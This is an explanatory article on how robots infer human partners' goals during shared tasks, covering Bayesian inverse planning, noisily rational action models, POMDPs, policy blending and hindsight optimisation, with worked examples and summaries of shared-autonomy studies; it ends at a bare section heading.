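# How Robots Infer Human Partners' Goals and Intentions During Shared Tasks

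## What does it mean for a robot to infer a partner's goal?

In human–robot interaction, goal inference means estimating what a person is trying to achieve from their actions and situation. Engineers build it into assistive arms, factory robots, kitchen robots and automated vehicles because these machines have to choose their next movement while the person is still acting. Much of the research concerns shared tasks, in which the machine has to fit its help to a plan that nobody has stated.

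For example, a person might use a joystick to steer a robot arm with a fork toward one of several bites of food on a plate. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) used such an arm in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* to study shared autonomy, which combines a person's commands with the robot's own planning to reach a goal the person sets. Their joystick had only two axes, so the user had to switch between three modes, each controlling some of the arm's movements. Disabled users often have to work this way, and it is slow. The robot could take over much of the steering if it could identify the bite the person wanted, but a push to the left is consistent with every bite on the left side of the plate.

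How much a robot needs to infer depends on how closely its work is tied to its partner's. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bütepage and Kragic (2017) distinguish instruction, where the person directs and the robot follows, from cooperation, where each works alone on part of a shared job, and collaboration, where each one's actions depend on the other's. Two cooks who split the sauce and the vegetables are cooperating. They begin collaborating when one notices that the other will need onions too and cuts enough for both. A robot that only takes orders can manage without estimating its partner's goal, but one that has to decide whether to cut extra onions needs that estimate.

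### Goals, intentions and internal states

A goal is the outcome a person is pursuing, such as a particular bite, dish or destination. An intention is what the person is about to do to achieve it, such as reaching left. An internal state is a condition of the person that affects how they act, such as attention, workload, fatigue or driving style.

| Setting | Goal | Intention | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
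| Kitchen | A fruit parfait | To fetch the oats | Distracted by a phone call |
| Factory bench | A gearbox with its bearing in place | To reach into the left-hand bin | Tired at the end of a shift |
| Road | The bus stop on the far side | To step off the kerb | Has not noticed the car |

A robot can often be right about a partner's next action and wrong about the goal, or the reverse. Fetching oats is a step in making both a parfait and a bowl of oatmeal, so a robot can predict the reach correctly and still infer the wrong dish. A cook can also make the same dish in many orders, so a robot can infer the right dish and predict the wrong next step. Internal states such as fatigue complicate both estimates. If a tired worker pauses over two bins, and the robot's model treats every pause as hesitation between two parts, the robot will mistake a sign of fatigue for evidence about the goal.

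Researchers use "goal" and "intention" inconsistently. In *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, a review of recent work, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) found that both words could refer to strategies, choices of object or preferences, and they call the notion of intention "complicated and ill defined". They sort the field by whether the robot estimates intentions and goals, features of the person such as trust or fatigue, or plain movement through space, which a system can forecast without assuming anything about what the person wants. In *A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics* (2025), "intention" covers both the desired outcome and the planned action. So anyone comparing accuracy figures between studies has to check what the robot was guessing, since picking one of four bins is much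 easier than picking one of thirty recipes.

### From joystick pushes to probabilities

Most methods share a few terms. The state is the parts of the present situation that affect what happens next. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the state of the world (where the objects are), of the person and of the robot. An action is something the person or the robot can do in that state. A cost is a number for how undesirable an action or a whole route is, usually because it takes time, distance or effort. Some researchers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.

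A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policies useful for inferring goals are conditional on a goal, so they describe how this person would probably act if the goal were the melon or if it were the strawberry. One goal may need several policies. For an omelette, Ghose and colleagues would include policies that add the ingredients in different orders, and average over them to get the probability of any single step.

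The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the possible goals. After observing an action, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update this belief by multiplying each goal's old probability by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose there are three bites, on the left, in the middle and on the right, and the robot starts with a belief of one third for each. The fork hovers just right of the middle bite. A person who wanted the left bite would push left with probability 0.8, one who wanted the middle bite with probability 0.4, and one who wanted the right bite with probability 0.1, perhaps by a slip of the hand. If the person pushes left, the robot's belief becomes about 62 per cent for the left bite, 31 per cent for the middle and 8 per cent for the right. A second push left would raise the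 left bite to 79 per cent if the same probabilities still applied, but they might not, because the fork has moved. Once the fork is past the middle bite, hardly anyone who wanted that bite would keep pushing left, so a second push would nearly rule it out.

The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the three input numbers. Hoffman and colleagues credit Bayesian methods with showing exactly which assumptions link actions to goals, but note that the answer depends heavily on those assumptions and on the starting belief. A common way to get the numbers is to assume that people choose efficient actions more often than inefficient ones, which is the core of the noisily rational model. The main alternative is to train a neural network on recorded behaviour to predict goals directly from observations, but this requires a lot of data about people, which is hard to collect,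 and the resulting model is difficult to inspect.

A robot also has to act while it is still uncertain which of several goals its partner has. The standard formal model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and penalties or rewards. Part of the state can be hidden from the robot, which receives only noisy evidence about it. In the eating example, the hidden part is the bite the person has chosen. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that matters. Hoffman and colleagues doubt that this holds for people, whose responses often depend on memories that a list of object positions would leave out.

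A robot can infer its partner's goal online, during the task and fast enough to change what it does next, or offline, from a recording of the finished task. People do both, and *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) tested models of human judgement on online and retrospective versions of the problem. For a robot, offline inference is mostly useful for training and evaluation, since a system that identifies the strawberry only once the fork is in it is too late to help. The acceptable delay depends on the partner. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 12 to 14 seconds of computation per step for a cooking robot, which may be bearable when cook and robot take turns but would be too slow at a pedestrian crossing.

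### What a robot can observe

Joystick input is the most direct evidence of the person's goal, because the person directs it at the robot, but it is coarse. Other signals come from the body. In the 2025 survey of factory systems, they fall into physical, physiological and contextual cues.

Hand and arm motion shows where a reach is heading once it has begun. Gaze often shows this earlier, since people tend to look at a thing before they move towards it. Speech can name the goal or narrow the possibilities. Force is a useful cue when both partners hold the same object. In one system that the survey covers, a person polishes a car emblem held by the robot. A sensor in the robot's wrist samples the forces 500 times a second, and a classifier uses them to distinguish polishing from an attempt to move the arm or take the piece away. Natural movements were ambiguous, which biased the classifier.

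Physiological signals are mostly evidence of a person's internal state. Hoffman and colleagues describe a system that estimates mental workload from the intervals between heartbeats, then adjusts the speed and smoothness of the robot's movements. Scalp electrodes can also detect where someone is looking on the workbench, but the version in the factory survey needed two seconds of gaze, and its accuracy was as low as 50 per cent for some people.

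Contextual cues require no measurement of the person. A half-assembled gearbox narrows down which part comes next, regardless of who is assembling it, and an object's state is often easier to recognise from sensor data than a person's action.

Turning any of this into clean observations is a separate problem, and goal-inference experiments often avoid it. The physical trials of the 2025 cooking study took place in a mock kitchen, with coloured beads for liquids and appliances that had no heat or blades. Ghose and colleagues had participants say each action aloud, so the robot never had to recognise actions on camera.

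### Asking, watching and acting to learn

Robots need to infer goals partly because asking does not always work. Some goals are hard to put into words. Javdani and colleagues point out that the choices may form a continuum, such as the exact place to set an object down or the size of a bite. In an example from Ghose and colleagues, a person who says "I want oatmeal for breakfast" hasn't specified whether to use milk or water, which toppings to get out, or what order to do things in. The robot could ask about each detail or require step-by-step instructions, but either would give the person more work. Some people cannot easily speak, and others are in the middle of another conversation or have their hands full. A driver approaching a stranger at a crossing has no practical way to talk to them.

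Still, one good question can settle what ten more observations would not, particularly when the remaining goals share most of their early steps. In the 2025 study, Ghose and colleagues proposed a rule for when to ask. The robot measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, which is zero when one goal has all the probability and highest when all goals are equally likely. It asks when this uncertainty exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum. It picks the question whose possible answers would reduce the uncertainty most, such as "Warm or chilled?" to distinguish oatmeal from parfait.

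In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot had no list of the possible dishes. Without asking questions, its top guess was right at 57.5 per cent of the steps. When it asked about two questions per session, that rose to 75 or 79 per cent, depending on the language model used. The correct dish was among its top three guesses about 98 per cent of the time even without questions, so the questions mostly helped it choose between a few similar dishes, which is where one would expect asking to help. But the simulated cooks answered immediately and never got annoyed, and the designers chose the formula that set the penalty for interrupting. The only trials with people were three demonstrations with members of the research group, so it is still unknown how often a real cook would put up with being asked.

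A robot can learn a partner's goal by asking, or by passively watching and updating its belief from whatever the person happens to do. Probing falls between the two. The robot chooses its own action partly because the person's response will be informative. In the 2026 study by Ghose and colleagues, a person and a robot gather ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients and leaves the combining to the person, who then has to put the kale into either the bowl or the pan. That choice reveals the dish without either of them speaking, and the robot has done a useful share of the work.

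### From plan recognition to robots

Artificial intelligence researchers were studying this problem, which they called plan recognition, before these robots existed. In *The plan recognition problem*, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) described BELIEVER, a system they offered as a psychological theory of how people understand what someone else is doing. In this theory, the observer infers the actor's goal and organises the actions into a plan. By the time of Kautz (1991), researchers had applied the idea to understanding stories, interpreting language and designing computer interfaces. Kautz treated plan recognition as the inverse of planning and complained that nearly all the work had been limited to particular kinds of recognition in particular domains.

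In the 1990s, many researchers built belief–desire–intention models, which drew on philosophical work from the 1980s. These models reasoned explicitly about what an agent believed, wanted and intended to do, and they could represent false beliefs, long-term intentions and conditional plans.

Cognitive scientists then framed the question in terms of probability. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) assumed that agents tend to pursue their goals rationally within the limits of their surroundings, and used Bayes' rule to infer the goals of simple animated figures from their actions. They developed the approach further in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They were modelling how people infer goals, but a robot could use the same calculation.

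Meanwhile, roboticists were studying how a robot should use such a prediction. In 2007, Hoffman and Breazeal showed that a robot that anticipated its partner's next action finished a joint task more efficiently, and that people had a higher opinion of its contribution. Later systems, including the arm with the fork, estimate the goal and choose how to help in the same loop, which repeats many times during a task.

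Hoffman and colleagues observe that today's robots mostly reduce a person's intentions to one of several goals, a point in space, or one of a few strategies, and seldom predict much beyond the next action. Newer methods have largely dropped the conditional plans and false beliefs that older programs tried to represent. But they can handle noisy sensor data and infer a goal while the person is still moving, which matters more than representing false beliefs when a robot is helping someone carry a table.

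## How does a robot reason backwards from actions to goals?

A robot can use Bayes' rule to revise its belief about a person's goal once it knows how probable each action is under each goal. Inverse planning supplies those probabilities. The robot plans how to reach each candidate goal as if it were the person, then checks how well the observed actions fit each plan. Baker and colleagues argued for this approach in 2009. Earlier programs needed either ready-made probabilities or a large set of recorded actions, whereas a model of planning can predict behaviour in a situation that nobody has recorded.

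### From costs to a belief

The robot starts with a list of candidate goals and can choose only from that list. Each goal has a starting probability, called the prior.

The robot then needs a cost for every action under every goal. In the grid world that Baker and colleagues used, each step cost its length, standing still cost as much as a step, and costs stopped adding up when the agent reached its goal. The inference uses the cost of an action plus the cost of finishing the task from wherever that action leads, a total that planners call Q. Steps to the left and right are the same length, but if the person wants a cup on the left, stepping right has a higher Q because they will have to come back.

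The noisily rational model turns these totals into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′, g))

Here s is the state, a the action and g the goal, and the sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken. The best action is the most probable, but the others are still possible, and the rationality parameter β sets how unlikely they are. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used the same rule for a robot teammate and described its two extremes. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, whatever its cost. As β approaches infinity, the person almost always takes the best action. Between these extremes, each extra unit of cost divides an action's probability by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 3.

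The value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the costs. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every cost, so a β of 2 in one study may describe a more erratic person than a β of 1 in another. A robot will read too much into each movement if its β is too high for its partner, and too little if its β is too low.

After each action the robot updates its belief:

P(g | all actions so far) ∝ P(a | s, g) × P(g | earlier actions)

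This is the same update as in the example with the three bites of food, and the sign ∝ ("proportional to") stands for the rescaling at the end.

### A cup on the left, a bowl on the right

Suppose a person's hand is at the edge of a table, with a cup to the left and a bowl to the right. The hand can move left, straight ahead or right. If the person wants the cup, moving left has the lowest cost, and moving straight ahead and moving right have costs 0.5 and 2 units above it. If the person wants the bowl, the costs of moving left and right are swapped. The robot needs only these differences, because adding the same amount to all three costs would leave the probabilities unchanged.

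With β = 1, the exponentials for the cup are 1, 0.607 and 0.135, which add up to 1.742. Dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities.

| Move | Extra cost if the goal is the cup | Probability | Extra cost if the goal is the bowl | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.574 | 2 | 0.078 |
| Straight | 0.5 | 0.348 | 0.5 | 0.348 |
| Right | 2 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.574 |

A move left is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the bowl. If the robot starts at even odds, one move left makes the odds 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.881 for the cup. A second move left multiplies the odds by 7.4, to about 55 to 1, and raises the probability to 0.982. A move straight ahead is equally likely under both goals, so it doesn't change the odds, however often the person repeats it. A move left followed by a move right also leaves the odds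 where they started.

The prior can outweigh a single move. If this person has used the bowl on nine mornings out of ten, the robot might start with a probability of 0.9 for the bowl. One move to the left then raises the cup's probability only to 0.45. A second raises it to 0.86, making the cup the more likely goal.

As with the fork, the costs would actually change as the hand moved, so the robot has to recalculate Q at each new position.

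### Adding up the possible futures

Q includes the cost of finishing the job, which the robot can calculate in two ways. It can use the lowest-cost remaining route, but this assumes that a person who is erratic now will be perfect from the next step on. Or it can apply the exponential rule to whole sequences of actions, so that the probability of a sequence falls exponentially with its total cost. To find the probability of one action, the robot then adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with it. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this second method in 2008, and Javdani and colleagues adopted it for their robot arm.

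The soft value function, V, does this without listing the sequences:

Q(s, a, g) = C(s, a, g) + V(s′, g)

V(s, g) = −log Σ exp(−Q(s, a, g))

P(a | s, g) = exp(V(s, g) − Q(s, a, g))

C is the immediate cost of the action and s′ is the state it leads to. If the outcome is uncertain, the robot averages V over the possible next states. The formula has no β because the scale of the costs has the same effect. The computer starts at the last time step, where nothing remains to be done, and works back to the present. If the outcome of each action is certain, exp(−V) equals the sum of exp(−cost) over every possible future sequence of actions.

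V behaves like a blurred minimum. In the cup example it is −log(1.742), or −0.555, slightly below the zero cost of the best move, and exp(−0.555 − 0) gives 0.574 for moving left, as before. The blurring matters when there are several good ways to continue. A position with one route of cost 3 to the goal has a soft value of 3, but with two such routes the value falls to 3 − log 2, or about 2.31. The model therefore gives more probability to moves that keep several good routes open, which a calculation based only on the lowest-cost route would not do.

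On a grid, the computer can store V in a table with one entry for each position and time step. A table doesn't work for continuous motion, because the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many sequences. Dividing the space into pieces doesn't help much, because a gripper's position and orientation take six numbers, and splitting each into 100 steps gives a trillion states for every goal.

Javdani and colleagues avoided this problem with an approximation that Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa had published in 2013. It considers only routes near the best one and assumes that the cost curves upwards at a constant rate on either side, which lets the robot replace the soft values with ordinary lowest-cost route values. They also chose a simple cost, which is constant while the hand is far from a target and falls in proportion to distance once the hand is close, because they had noticed that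 users move fast at first and slow down to line up the grasp. With this cost, hovering near an object counts as evidence that it is the goal. An object can be grasped from many angles, so each goal had several target poses, and the robot took a soft minimum over them. The calculations have a closed formula, and the arm could update its belief and its movement 50 times a second. They admit that a better cost is possible, since this one ignores obstacles.

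In shared control, the robot causes part of the arm's motion because it is already helping with the goals it considers likely. If it counted that motion as evidence of the person's goal, it would keep raising its confidence in its own guess. Javdani and colleagues therefore updated the robot's belief about the goal from the person's joystick commands alone.

### People seem to infer goals in much the same way

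Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning as a theory of human judgement. In their first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the position of one goal, the dot's path, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

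A gap in the wall tests whether viewers consider what the dot could have done instead. If the dot goes the long way round despite the gap, it probably isn't heading for the goal just behind the gap, and viewers rated that goal less likely from early on. When the wall was solid, viewers could infer much less from the same detour, and they rated the two goals on the far side about equally likely.

In the second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people watched complete journeys and then rated which of two new routes the same alien would take from a different starting point. The researchers compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule based only on the dot's latest move.

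| Model | Judging during the journey | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way to the goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest heading only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The numbers are correlations with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match. Some form of inverse planning did best in each experiment, though the best form varied. The version with a stop on the way did best in the third experiment because viewers who saw several journeys detour through the same empty square concluded that the alien meant to go there.

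The heading rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, but it failed in a small group of trials where the latest moves fitted two goals equally and the earlier ones did not. When the dot had gone around a wall instead of through its gap, viewers still rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other several steps later, while the heading rule rated them about equal. So on an open table with well-separated objects, a robot might infer a person's goal almost as well by extending the line of their hand's movement as by using a planning model. Planning is worth the extra computation where there are obstacles and detours.

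The best value of β also depended on the rest of the model. In the first experiment, it was 0.5 for the version with a fixed goal and 2 for the version with changing goals. A model with one fixed goal can account for a detour only as noise, which lowers the best-fitting β. A low β may therefore mean that the person behaves erratically, or that the robot's list of goals is too simple.

These correlations are with the opinions of onlookers, who watched dots move along paths the experimenters had drawn. The experiments are good evidence that people interpret others as roughly rational planners, but a robot's inferences also depend on people moving like rational planners, which the experiments did not test.

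### Plans that fail

The noisily rational model explains a bad move only as a slip, but people often go wrong because they didn't think far enough ahead. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) give the example of a game with locked doors, keys that work once, and three coloured gems. A player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door in the way, without noticing that reaching the gem takes two more keys, which the player should have collected first. The player can now never reach the gem. Some earlier programs cannot explain this sequence because they assumed that the person could always still reach the goal, yet to a human observer, unlocking that door is the clearest sign of what the player wants.

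Sequential Inverse Plan Search models the person as a planner with a limited search budget. The budget is a random number of positions to consider, usually a moderate one. The modeled person searches for a route with a noisy version of A\*, a standard algorithm that explores promising options first. When the budget runs out, they follow the partial plan to the last promising position they found. They plan again when they get there, or sooner if something unexpected happens. The randomness is in the planning, so once the person has a plan, they carry it out.

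To infer a goal, the program keeps a set of guesses called particles, ten for each goal in the main experiments. Each particle pairs a goal with a partial plan. After every observation, the program extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the particles that made the observation likely. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops the weak ones. This takes much less computation than the older approach, which has to compute a complete policy for every goal before the person has done anything.

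The researchers compared their method with the older approach, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, on four kinds of simulated puzzle. They also gave one version of the older method the observed paths in advance, so that it could focus its computation on the relevant positions. No robot could have that information during a task, but this version gives an idea of what the older method could do with enough computing time. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per step.

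| Puzzle | Goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Older method | Older method, paths known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger to a destination | 3 | 67%, 2.55 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.01 s |
| Stacking lettered blocks into a word | 5 | 91%, 4.15 s | 56%, 63.6 s | 96%, 2.12 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28.0 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.00 s |

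In the gem and server puzzles, the older method did no better than chance because its calculations had not settled after 250,000 iterations. Most of the new method's advantage there came from being able to complete its calculations. By this late stage, the version with advance knowledge was ahead in all four puzzles. But halfway through, Sequential Inverse Plan Search was ahead in three of them, and an early answer is more useful to a robot meant to help.

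The new method also came closer to human judgement. In a pilot with eight people and ten recorded paths, six of which were inefficient or failed, its inferences correlated with the human ones at 0.89. The older method's correlated at 0.51, even with advance knowledge. When a player turned back to fetch a second key, both the people and the new method switched their guess to the blue gem. The older method kept a high probability on the yellow gem because it assumes every action is a little random, so walking back is not very unlikely even for a player who wants the yellow gem.

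Simulated agents produced most of the test paths, and the inefficient ones came from the same kind of planner that the method assumes, which favours the method. On paths from five human players, it still ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the gem games and 73 per cent of the block puzzles at the three-quarter mark. All the tests used puzzles with neatly labelled actions, and the method took between 0.7 and 6.6 seconds to process each new step after the initial set-up, which is far too slow for a joystick-controlled arm.

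Later work has partly merged the two approaches. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) returns to noisily rational choices between actions, but estimates the cost of each route with a limited search that is updated as the person acts. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals, the search budget and the number of steps.

### Does it help the person?

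Liu and colleagues tested whether a robot that infers goals makes a better teammate. They recruited 234 people online and analysed data from 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and six because of an experimental error. Each participant controlled a cartoon figure on a screen and worked with a cartoon robot to clear five or six tasks as fast as possible. Some tasks needed both partners at once, and either partner could do the others alone.

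Each participant worked with three robots. One made a plan at the start and kept to it unless it became impossible. A reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a task. A predictive robot made new plans while the person was still on the way. It assumed the person would go to their likely destination and worked out the fastest way to share the remaining tasks. For half of the participants, the predictive robot was given the destination as soon as they chose it. For the other half, it had to infer the destination with the noisily rational model.

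The reactive robot's teams finished 0.52 seconds faster than the fixed robot's. Compared with the reactive robot, the robot that inferred the destination saved another 0.47 seconds, and the one that knew it saved 0.69. The inferring robot therefore achieved about two thirds of the time saving possible with perfect knowledge, although it had the wrong goal 27 per cent of the time. On a seven-point scale covering qualities such as trust and fluency, participants rated the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive one, and the reactive one 0.72 points above the fixed one. The partners also got in each other's way less often, going for the same one-person task 18.1 per cent of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6 per cent with the reactive one and 8.6 per cent with the inferring one.

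Half a second is not much, and the 15 layouts were not typical. The researchers picked them because simulations showed the reactive and predictive robots performing very differently, with some layouts favouring one robot and some the other. Participants only clicked on a task, and the computer then moved the figure along a curve that started slightly to one side, so that the robot would sometimes guess wrong. The experiment shows that anticipation is useful even when it is often mistaken, but it can't show how well the noisily rational model fits real human movement.

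Mistakes did little harm in this game. A robot that guessed wrong usually went off to do another task that needed doing anyway, and it could change its plan at the next step. Wrong guesses can do more harm in a kitchen. In their 2026 study, Ghose and colleagues ran two cooking demonstrations with a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the human partner. A robot that passively inferred the recipe acted on poor early guesses. It poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender and fetched lettuce that the dish did not need. These errors made the recipe harder to infer later, and the task took ten extra steps.

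*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Bayesian goal inference on a physical robot arm that 12 people steered with a joystick to perform tabletop tasks. A language model proposes possible goals, and the robot updates its belief in each one according to how well the joystick input matches the motion it would make toward that goal. If the input fits none of them, the robot hands back full control. Participants spent less time steering than with other shared-autonomy systems and were more satisfied, but they still had to correct fine errors in the robot's movements.

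In *Assistron* (2026), 17 novices used speech and a joystick to direct a robot arm, moving objects to match a picture that the robot could not see. The system halved the time they spent actively controlling the arm compared with using the joystick alone, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the inference from that of the assistance. People who were slowest with the joystick saved the most time, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of that correlation is expected, because slower people have more time to save.

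These newer systems keep the Bayes update but often drop the explicit costs, so the designer doesn't have to write a cost function. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), the robot learns a policy for each goal from demonstrations, and a joystick command is stronger evidence for a goal the more it resembles what the robot would do to reach it. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model generates plausible human actions for each possible target in a construction task and compares them with what the person did. Both approaches still rely on an assumption about how people behave, which is now built into a trained model. With the learned policies, for example, a person who approaches the cup from an angle that the demonstrations never covered gives the robot weaker evidence for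 the cup than someone who moves the way the robot would.

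## How can a robot help before it knows the goal?

A robot can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each goal, but for much of a task no goal may be probable enough to act on with confidence. Most shared-autonomy systems leave the work to the person until the evidence improves, but an assistive arm can instead look for movements that would be useful whichever goal turns out to be right.

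### Predict-then-act

Shared autonomy began with machines that corrected an operator's movements without having to guess a goal. In 1963, Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's input was imprecise. But an arm that might be reaching for any of several objects has to guess which one. The usual design is predict-then-act, in which the robot withholds help until it has predicted one goal with enough confidence, then helps with that goal only.

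Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave this kind of help a general form, which they call policy blending:

movement = (1 − α) U + α P

U is the person's command, P is the movement the robot would make towards the goal it has predicted, and α is the weight on P, between 0 and 1. If the person pushes straight ahead at 10 centimetres a second, P is 10 centimetres a second to the left, and α is 0.3, the robot's hand moves ahead at 7 centimetres a second and left at 3. Many older methods are special cases of this blend. For example, if a robot takes over completely when it gets close to an object, its α jumps from 0 to 1 at that point.

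The weight depends on the robot's confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. A designer can also use the probability of the most likely goal as the measure of confidence.

Suppose the person in the cup-and-bowl example is steering a robot's gripper with a joystick, and the robot helps only when one goal has a probability of at least 0.9. After one push to the left, the cup's probability is 0.881, so the robot does nothing. After a second push, it is 0.982, and the robot starts helping. The threshold delays help by one push when the two objects are well separated, but in a cluttered scene it can delay help for most of the task. If one object is directly behind another, every movement along that line fits both goals equally well, so the robot cannot tell which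 object the person wants until the gripper reaches the nearer one.

Lowering the threshold brings help sooner but makes wrong help more common. Dragan and Srinivasa measured this trade-off with eight students, who steered a robot arm by moving their own bodies to grasp one of two objects. In the timid mode, α rose with confidence but stopped well short of full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers gave the robot the right goal in some trials. In others, they had it always predict the nearest object when the person wanted the farther one.

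Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added 30 seconds. Aggressive help was faster than timid help only on hard tasks when the robot predicted correctly. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, the two were about equal, and timid help was better whenever the prediction was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help would be more efficient overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases, but this is a rough guide at best because the study had eight participants. People recovered from aggressive mistakes by quickly moving against the robot, which lowered its confidence in its prediction and gave them back control.

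Blending has a second weakness. The person and the robot each choose a sensible movement, but nothing checks that the combination is sensible too. If the person steers to the left of a jug and the robot plans to go to the right of it, the average of the two paths can hit the jug.

### Choosing for several goals at once

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) removes the threshold. It treats the task as a POMDP in which the positions of the arm and objects are known and only the person's goal is hidden. At each step the person gives a command, and the robot updates its belief about the goal and adds a movement of its own. The robot tries to choose movements that minimize the expected cost of the whole task, taking into account what it might learn along the way.

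To find the exact best movement, the robot would have to consider every command the person might give, how each would change its belief about the goal, and the best response to that belief, at every step until the task ends. This is not feasible when positions and movements are continuous. Fern and Tadepalli showed that the exact problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it has no known efficient solution, even for a much simpler assistant that only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject.

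Hindsight optimisation, which researchers also call QMDP, replaces this calculation with an average:

Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

In this formula, b is the robot's belief about the goal, x the physical situation, u the person's command and a the robot's movement. Q_g is the cost of making the movement and then finishing the task as well as possible if the goal is g. The robot computes this cost for each goal, weights it by the goal's probability, adds the results, and picks the movement with the lowest total.

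Suppose the robot's movements in the cup-and-bowl example have the same extra costs as the person's, which are 0 for going towards the correct object, 2 for going towards the wrong one and 0.5 for going straight. If p is the probability that the goal is the cup, the expected extra cost is 2(1 − p) for going left, 0.5 for going straight and 2p for going right.

| Situation | Probability of the cup | Left | Straight | Right |
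|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Break-even point | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After one push left | 0.881 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.76 |
| After two pushes left | 0.982 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.96 |

At even odds, the robot goes straight ahead, which brings the gripper closer to both objects. Left becomes the best choice once the cup's probability passes 0.75, so a single push is enough to turn the robot. The robot with a 0.9 threshold would still be waiting. The probability at which the robot commits now depends on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for going left towards the wrong object were 4 instead of 2, the robot would need a probability of 0.875 before turning.

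Sometimes no movement helps with several goals. When the gripper is directly between two equally likely objects, the pulls towards them cancel out and the robot does nothing until the person's commands favour one. The robot's help then grows with the difference between the two probabilities, so in this position the method behaves like blending.

Javdani and colleagues also had to predict what the person would do next, because the cost of finishing depends on it. They assumed that the person would stop and the robot would finish alone, which kept errors in the model of the person out of this part of the calculation. Far from the objects, their robot moved towards every goal in proportion to its probability. Close to a likely target, it helped less and less so that the person could adjust the final grasp. Hauser's 2013 system also planned for a set of possible goals, but it required the cost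 to be squared distance. The hindsight method accepts any cost for which the robot can compute the cost of finishing.

### Why the estimate is too low

Each Q_g comes from planning as though the robot knew the goal, so averaging them assumes that the robot will learn the goal immediately after its next movement and make no mistakes from then on. At even odds, the calculation gives going straight a penalty of 0.5 and adds nothing for later errors. In practice, the person might push straight ahead again, leaving the odds even, and the robot would have to choose again without knowing the goal.

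Hindsight optimisation gives a lower bound on the true cost, so any error is an underestimate. It averages the lowest cost for each goal, while a robot that doesn't know the goal has to pick one movement and accept its average cost across the goals. An average of minimums can never exceed the minimum of the averages. In the example, each object has some movement with no extra cost, so hindsight optimisation gives an estimate of zero, but the best single movement has an average cost of 0.5.

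The same assumption explains why the robot never seeks information. It could move the gripper to a spot where someone who wants the cup and someone who wants the bowl would have to push in opposite directions, which would reduce its uncertainty later. But the calculation already sets later uncertainty to zero, so it includes the penalty for the detour but not the benefit. A robot that is meant to probe for its partner's goal needs a different approximation.

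Javdani and colleagues thought it acceptable for a joystick-controlled arm not to act just to learn the person's goal. The person is constantly giving commands, which already provide evidence, and earlier research suggested that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers. The argument is weaker when the person gives few commands, and good assistance tends to reduce the number of commands.

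### Keeping the robot's help out of the evidence

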